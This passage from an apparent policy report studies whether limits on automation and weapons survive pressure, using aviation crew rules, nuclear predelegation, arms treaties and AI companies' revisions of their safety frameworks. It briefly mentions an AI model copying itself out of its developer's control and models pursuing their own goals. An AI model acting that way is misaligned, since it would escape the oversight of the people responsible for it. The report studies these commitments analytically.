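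The evidence for outside enforcement is weaker but still useful. Reuter's result for independent enforcement bodies is an association in a sample of 51 rules, few of which had such a body. Responsible Care and the emissions targets fit the pattern, because neither had an effective enforcer and the results were poor or hard to trace. But neither study compared otherwise similar promises with and without enforcement. The EU's experience in 2003 also shows a risk in the choice of enforcers, since the ministers who had to decide on penalties came from governments that might later face penalties themselves.

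Commitments do not seem to last just because outsiders can see when they are abandoned. Governments devalued their currencies even though everyone would notice, and the firms that openly missed their emissions targets went unpunished. In Reuter's data, rules that attracted more media attention were no more likely to be kept. Real-time warnings were associated with compliance, possibly because they arrived while the government could still change course. This fits Lohmann's argument that a commitment needs an audience that can both notice a breach and punish it.

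The idea that a rule lasts if its repeal would immediately hurt some group remains a conjecture. Bleaney and Tian offer slight evidence for it, since they found that countries with small populations were less likely to devalue. They reason that imports weigh more heavily in prices there, so households feel a devaluation sooner. But openness to trade, which measures that exposure more directly, had no significant effect. Coalition agreements may also offer slight evidence, because a party can leave the government if its budget rule is broken, but Reuter did not test that explanation. If a firm dropped human approval, its reviewers would lose their jobs immediately, but none of these studies measured whether a group in that position can save a rule.

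## Case histories: rules that kept humans in charge or banned a weapon

A government or company may drop a limit because machines have become good enough that the limit is unnecessary, because a rival is gaining an advantage, or because the people who defended the limit have lost power. Compliance statistics don't distinguish between these causes. The history of a single rule can help separate them because it shows who made each decision and in what order.

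### A third person in the cockpit

A US rule once directly protected flight engineers' jobs. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, required every airliner with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the rule to a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft. At hearings in 1947, the pilots' and engineers' unions argued that growing traffic and increasingly complex aircraft were tiring pilots, so a third person was needed. Most manufacturers and airlines objected. The exceptions were Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation airliner for a crew of three, and two airlines that had committed to the Constellation. These companies had little to lose from the rule, and it would raise their competitors' costs.

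Weight was easy to check but only a rough guide to how hard an aircraft was to fly. In a 1964 study, the board concluded that crew size should depend on the complexity of the operation and the resulting workload. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, abolished the weight rule in April 1965. Manufacturers of new aircraft now had to show that the crew they proposed could handle the work. The FAA certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

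The unions kept the third cockpit seat at some airlines for much longer. In 1970 federal arbitrators required United to fly its 737s with three-person crews throughout the next union contract, and three other airlines then accepted the same terms. Aloha Airlines won the right to use two pilots in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in a 1976 contract. Wien's pilots went on strike over its removal in 1977, and in 1979 a presidential board got both sides to accept two-person crews. United had to fly the 737 with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

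The regulator changed the rule in 1965 after changing its mind about what made a cockpit safe. Union weakness does not seem to have been the cause, since the unions were still strong enough to win at United five years later. Union power explains why some airlines carried a third person in the cockpit for years while others flew the same aircraft with two. So workers whose jobs depend on a limit can prolong it after the law stops requiring it, at least where they can strike, but in this case they did not make it permanent.

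Competition probably made the third cockpit crew member harder to defend, since an airline that kept one had to pay an extra salary on every flight. Ten airlines flew 39 two-crew jets in 1965, and 227 airlines flew 2,457 by the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989).

### The safety record with two pilots

The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9 that the FAA had certified for two pilots in 1980. The pilots' union called off a planned walkout in March 1981 after the government agreed to appoint a task force, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. Its three members were McLucas, a former FAA head; Drinkwater, a NASA pilot; and Leaf, an Air Force general. Their staff compared accident rates on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

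| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, where the typical accident was an injury in turbulence. McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews and that safety did not justify adding a third person to the DC-9-80.

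That conclusion is slightly stronger than the numbers support. Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and the two-crew jets were mostly smaller aircraft on shorter routes. Some of the evidence favored a third crew member. When crews of three reported a near-collision that someone had noticed in time for evasive action, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. But pilots filed these reports voluntarily, and crews of three reported more near-collisions per departure than crews of two.

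By 1981, two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures, and accident rates had fallen sharply as two-crew aircraft became more common. Any harm from dropping the third crew member was too small to detect in that record. If the 80,000-pound rule had been permanent, airlines would have paid indefinitely for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate. This is the best evidence in these histories against making limits permanent, but it concerns a reduction from three people to two, who still flew the aircraft and checked each other's decisions. The record provides little evidence about removing the last person, which is what a ban on full automation forbids.

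The task force also noticed that pilots used to crews of three doubted that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two saw no difference. A regulator deciding whether a human is still necessary should therefore be careful about relying on the opinions of the people who currently do the job, even if they are sincere.

### One pilot while the other sleeps

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rests. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, opened a rulemaking project on the idea, with the condition that such flights be at least as safe as today's. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centers used interviews, a large survey and two sets of flight simulator experiments to study whether the flights could meet that condition.

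Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that, besides sharing the work, a second pilot notices when a colleague becomes incapacitated and catches mistakes. In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice the incapacitation, and no existing sensor detects it as well. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned to the cockpit.

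Waking the resting pilot is a poor substitute. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and the test procedure barred pilots from making decisions for the first 15 minutes after waking. Many participants found this rule hard to follow in an emergency, especially when the captain had just woken. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because one pilot was scheduled to be alone for 150 minutes and healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

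Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated." AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned cockpit systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work, and their conclusion does not prove that the idea is dangerous. But the regulator had required proof from those who wanted to remove a pilot, so the missing evidence counted in favor of keeping two. The same kind of test allowed manufacturers to remove the flight engineer after 1965. An organization that limits AI autonomy only until systems are reliable could likewise require proof from whoever wants to lift the limit, and have an outsider judge it.

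Unions are still campaigning to keep a second pilot in the cockpit. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* (2026) that it was joining a campaign led by pilots' unions. Its member unions, which represent nearly 16.5 million workers, had voted in 2024 to oppose any reduction in crews.

Regulators can also restore a human role they had allowed operators to remove. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets that normally require two pilots. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that a review had found "widespread noncompliance" with the terms of the exemptions. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the policy had lasted 40 years and that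 its withdrawal affected roughly 1,250 aircraft. The reversal was practical partly because the industry still had plenty of pilots who could fill the second seat.

### Nuclear decisions made in advance

Since 1948, US policy has left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The Pentagon restated the president's sole authority in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). In the 1950s, officials feared that the decision might come too late. A Soviet strike on Washington could kill the president, and an attack by bombers could leave no time to consult him.

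The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 paper, allowed the president to authorize the use of nuclear weapons in advance. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) uses declassified documents to show that President Eisenhower did so in stages. In late 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in 1957 and instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands in late 1959.

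Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much authority. He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). A commander could act only in a major attack, and only until he could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad, so if Soviet-led troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

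Eisenhower's instructions outlasted his presidency. In January 1961 President Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative." Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were in force during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in early 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. A year later McNamara nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

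Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968. They had called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the responsible country, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, connects the change to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, which had made an automatic all-out strike more dangerous for the United States.

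Eisenhower delegated his authority because he faced pressure from a rival and feared that communications would fail. He delegated it to other people, and no machine had become good enough to replace the president. The public did not know about the instructions, so there was no public fight for defenders of presidential control to lose. Scholars began to refer to the instructions in print only in the early 1980s.

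Nobody had to repeal the principle of presidential control either, because Eisenhower could say he had made the decision, only earlier and in general terms. The Slotkin bill on autonomous weapons could allow something similar if setting parameters in advance counts as human involvement.

### Locks on the weapons

Kennedy put a physical limit on nuclear weapons because of a different fear. Many US weapons were in Europe, some intended for use by allied forces, and the United States wanted coded locks, known as permissive action links, to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or, in the National Security Archive's words, "a psychotic attempt to fire one." Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by US forces (White House's *National Security Action Memorandum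 No. 160* (1962)).

The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they prioritized readiness. Locks also covered only some weapons at first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until officials had considered a feasibility report.

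Unlike a written rule, a lock can stop someone who doesn't have the code. But it does not restrain the person who controls the code, and a president who wants to delegate can share it. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Smithsonian Magazine in *How the Presidency Took Control of America's Nuclear Arsenal* that the system rests on directives and regulations rather than laws, so policy can change greatly from one administration to the next. When Burr wrote in 2012, it was not publicly known whether any advance delegation still existed.

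### Submarines and merchant ships

The London protocol of 1936 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when they attacked merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea generally did not count as safe. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted the rule, which had no end date.

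Obeying the rule meant giving up most of what made a submarine useful. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and on the surface it was slow and so fragile that even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it. Germany at first ordered its submarines to follow the rules, but one of them sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in September 1939, killing more than a hundred people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Germany loosened its orders over the following months and in August 1940 declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines would attack almost any ship on sight.

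The United States abandoned the rule faster: the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The rule had depended partly on powerful neutral countries that wanted their ships to be safe. The United States, the most powerful of them, had now joined the war and stood to gain from sinking Japanese ships.

Rivalry was the main cause, and each side could point to the other's conduct. Submarines had not become better at sparing civilians. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, citing British orders and the American campaign in the Pacific. The protocol formally remained in force.

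### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, obliges its members "never under any circumstances" to use them. It has no end date, but a member can leave on six months' notice. If the member is at war when the six months end, it must wait until the war is over. The drafters tried to stop states from leaving when they would most want the weapon.

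Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The treaty's restriction on wartime withdrawal did not stop them from leaving because they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw in time, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for.

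These countries withdrew because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the limit, and not because mines had become safer for civilians. That fear also changed domestic politics, because campaigners against mines now had to argue with governments that were preparing for an invasion. But withdrawal was not inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty.

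The five governments did not break their promise, because they followed the exit procedure. The notice period gave other countries time to react, as Kydland and Prescott would have wanted, but it did not impose a large penalty for leaving. A company makes a similar promise if it bans full automation forever but keeps the right to cancel the ban on six months' notice.

### A ban on lasers that blind

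In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Such weapons were already feasible, and a Chinese company was advertising one that year. The Pentagon had been developing military lasers before it renounced those designed to blind. More than a hundred states have since joined the ban, and there is no well-documented case of an army using a prohibited laser in battle.

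The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people, and the treaty does not cover blindness as a side effect of a lawful use. The ban therefore took away little that armed forces needed. An army that cheated would gain little, since it already had other ways to disable soldiers, and it would face public disgust. The Red Cross and other opponents also won the ban before armies had built their plans, budgets and careers around the weapon.

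No inspectors enforce the ban, which suggests that it has lasted mainly because few governments have wanted to break it. It is therefore an encouraging precedent for a narrow ban that a government or firm adopts early, but weak evidence about a limit whose disadvantages grow every year, because it hasn't been tested under those conditions.

### Mechanisms without frequencies

Case histories can rule out some explanations by showing what happened first. The FAA dropped the weight rule before the pilots' unions lost their fight over the third seat, and Eisenhower delegated authority without any public defeat for the principle of presidential control. Comparisons within a case also help. Norway and Finland faced the same neighbor and made different choices, while United and Aloha flew the same aircraft with crews of different sizes. But several causes often act at once, and no one can test how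 submarine warfare in the Second World War would have differed if submarines had had room for passengers.

Four of the five rules gave way at least in part, but these histories cannot show how often such rules fail. Historians write about rules that were broken or fought over, because a rule that nobody wants to break leaves them little to study.

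## What AI companies have done to their own written commitments

AI safety frameworks are few enough to study in full, whereas historians tend to study rules that people fought over. Twelve companies published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and seven of those have issued more than one numbered or dated version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version and measured how the commitments changed.

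Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may." For each one, Zhu checked whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change in wording counted only if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Including commitments that appeared only in the later version, the comparison produced 710 entries.

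The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, they weakened, removed or moved the commitment.

| Company | Revisions compared | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 88% | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 46% | 57 |
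| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 65% | 22 |

Across the 12 revisions, companies left about 43 percent of their earlier commitments materially the same, strengthened 14 percent, and weakened, removed or moved the other 43 percent. That last group makes up about 75 percent of the changes to earlier commitments. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to 48 percent.

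The count also records each change as one weakening, whether large or small. Microsoft now promises to discuss how to improve its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Meta used to promise not to release a model that its tests rated as high-risk, and now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down.

### What the companies told their readers

Companies usually publish an account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each change. Eight of the 12 revisions had an account, while xAI published none for its four. The accounts clearly described 36 percent of the material changes in those eight revisions. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction, as when Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework.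 They omitted the remaining 30 percent. The share of silent changes is therefore 64 percent if disclosure requires a clear description, and 30 percent if mentioning the subject is enough.

Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, too close to suggest a real difference. So companies mentioned the subject about equally often in both cases but were vaguer when they loosened a commitment. Zhu does not conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what is new.

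The figures on silent changes are less certain than those on weakening. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, while language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks. No second person coded the documents. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which wrote some of the documents. When Zhu rechecked the disputed entries, the lenient figure for silent changes fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64. Codes from two other Claude models mostly matched Zhu's on how a commitment had changed, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

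The count covers only seven companies, and Anthropic alone accounts for 38 percent of the changes to existing commitments. With any one company excluded, the share of changes that weaken commitments is still between 67 and 78 percent. No comparable count exists for other industries, so it is unknown whether AI companies revise their promises more than, for example, chemical companies do.

### Promises too vague to break

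A framework can also be weak from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

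That standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. But Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing, so vague wording makes a framework look more durable than it is.

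In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored sixteen companies on whether their public behavior matched the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. The average score was slightly over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Most scored zero, though a company could have protections and still score zero if it hadn't disclosed them.

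### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. This was a promise to pause rather than to limit autonomy, but it had no end date and would disadvantage Anthropic most when rivals were close, so it shows how a company treats an open-ended promise under competition.

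Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how the clause grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a clearly malicious developer's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

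The new clause covered ordinary competition rather than an event that might never happen, as the original had. It also did badly on the tests economists apply to escape clauses, because Anthropic would judge for itself whether a rival's protections were equivalent, and lobbying for regulation is a light penalty for a company that already says it wants regulation.

The same revision weakened the commitment to pause. If a model needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3) before they were ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels." Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Later text still required the company to pause training in certain cases until its security was good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy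 Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only that summary would not have learned of the change.

Anthropic also adjusted rules that it found hard to meet. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. The 2024 version of its policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the same month it began using its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but each made a rule easier to meet just as the company was struggling with it or about to apply it.

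### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version on February 24, 2026, and no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved protection against theft by foreign governments into the second group. It also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it could not secure them any other way.

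In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the company went ahead with a model despite the risks. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

Anthropic was open about the main change and explained at length why it was giving up promises that it would have to keep alone. Still, its account of about 14,000 words clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted in this revision. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

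Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards needed for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible."

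The new policy adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firm A reasons the same way in the two-firm game, where it loses business to firm B if it alone keeps human approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says that this situation "has not yet arisen." The company therefore withdrew its promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. Britain similarly dropped its debt limit in 2008 when it was about to exceed it, so neither case would appear in a count of broken promises.

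Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, however, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on that risk for its newest model, so it may have wanted a better rule rather than an easier one, but the timing fits both explanations.

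### Which way the condition points

The old policy was already a conditional commitment because its escape clause let Anthropic lower its strong safeguards if rivals did not match them. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 instead starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The two rules might lead to similar behavior if every company could see what the others were doing. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the company follows its default, so reversing that default matters more than it might seem.

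Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only when it has no close competition. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development for as long as necessary to show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

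### The argument over binding promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought the old policy had been a mistake and had pushed for about a year to change it. He argued that binding promises are harder to get right than he once believed. A binding promise stops a company from doing the wrong thing later if the company predicts the future well, but otherwise it may force the company to spend its effort on measures that do little for safety, and staff will satisfy the wording of the rule instead of its purpose.

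Karnofsky also said the old rule put great pressure on Anthropic to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop development, perhaps for years. He didn't think this had led to any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. In his view, a public goal that is ambitious but achievable gets more done. The requirement to make models hard to misuse for biological weapons had worked that way, because it got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected.

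He rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a reason to pause too. If he is right, neither an unconditional promise nor a threat to resume development would have restrained them.

Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as a much firmer commitment. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said people had chosen jobs and made plans because they believed the company would pause. In their view, a policy that the company could rewrite whenever it became inconvenient was not a promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but he pointed out that its text had always allowed revisions and exceptions.

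Anyone who read the footnotes could find the escape clause. But people's trust in a promise depends on what they believe it says, and Anthropic let them believe it had made a stronger promise than the one it wrote. This gave Anthropic some of the benefits of being bound, such as recruits who cared about safety, while leaving it free to change course. The bankers in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment did something similar when they announced low inflation and then created higher inflation.

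Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is a stronger argument against letting a company decide when its own promise applies than against binding promises in general. Aviation avoids much of this problem because regulators, rather than the manufacturer that wants to remove a pilot, judge whether one pilot is safe enough. An outside body that decided whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold would have faced less pressure on its judgment, but the same difficulty interpreting unclear test results.

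Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI as a whole, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the third because they had already doubted that the company would pause. They welcomed the new reports, especially those on models that Anthropic uses internally before release, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

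They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They wrote that if the problem really is that no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The April 2 revision clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic wrote that neither update significantly changed the policy's substance. Zhu traced this revision separately and found that 56 of its 61 commitments were materially the same, four were weaker and one was new.

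At least one later change made the policy stricter. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to oversee its mission, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the company's choice of reviewers. The May revision changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

The first results of the non-binding goals are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. This fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

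On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also held back the general release of new models until it could detect misuse better, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

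Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, but the company was under pressure. More than a hundred protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not punish the company for a short delay.

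The episode shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence about whether others can count on a company to do so, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry needed to slow down, but that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable."

### Weapons pledges and clauses about rivals

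Google and OpenAI have withdrawn promises that were more closely related to autonomous weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight but no longer names anything it will not build.

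OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. It still banned using its services to develop weapons or harm people, but said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fit its mission. Two years later, it was supplying the Pentagon under a contract whose limits on autonomous weapons depend on the department's own policies.

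Some companies' safety frameworks also let them take their rivals' conduct into account. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, a change OpenAI listed openly. Google DeepMind's framework now lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If every developer has such a clause, one careless release can give all of them a reason to loosen their safeguards without breaking their own rules.

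### How much of this concerns autonomy

None of the promises described here was a standing ban on full automation. Google's pledge and OpenAI's military ban would have ruled out autonomous weapons, but only as part of much broader bans that also covered weapons under close human control. Anthropic's pause concerned how fast it could develop and release models. Zhu sorted framework commitments into nine categories, such as testing, security and disclosure, and none was for human approval of an AI system's actions.

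Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) once dealt more directly with a model acting on its own. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the first two versions, notes that the 2023 text was partly about containing a model that might try to copy itself out of the company's control, while the 2024 text was only about protecting the model from theft.

Anthropic's current policy treats full automation mainly as something to report. A Risk Report must cover any internal use of a model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research," but the policy does not require a person to approve each step of that research. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei has suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period limits an AI system only until it ends, after which the system can work without human approval.

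When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it mostly kept the commitments it was already meeting. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, and it had been running them for nine months at the time of the rewrite. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for employees to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. The promises it gave up were mostly about future models, and they would have become much more burdensome as those models arrived. Currency pegs and budget rules also lasted longer when they imposed little burden. If human approval follows the same pattern, companies will keep requiring it where it hardly slows them down and will reconsider it where agents have become much faster than their reviewers.

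## A limit tested by a customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the Pentagon threatened to punish the company for keeping a different limit. Anthropic's terms for military work barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to remove those bans, and the government carried out its threat.

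The lawsuits that followed made private emails and contract talks public. Much of the detail comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic later built special models for them, called Claude Gov, and gave them looser terms than its commercial customers get, allowing uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two bans were in force throughout, but nobody seems to have objected to them, and keeping the limit had cost Anthropic little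 up to that point.

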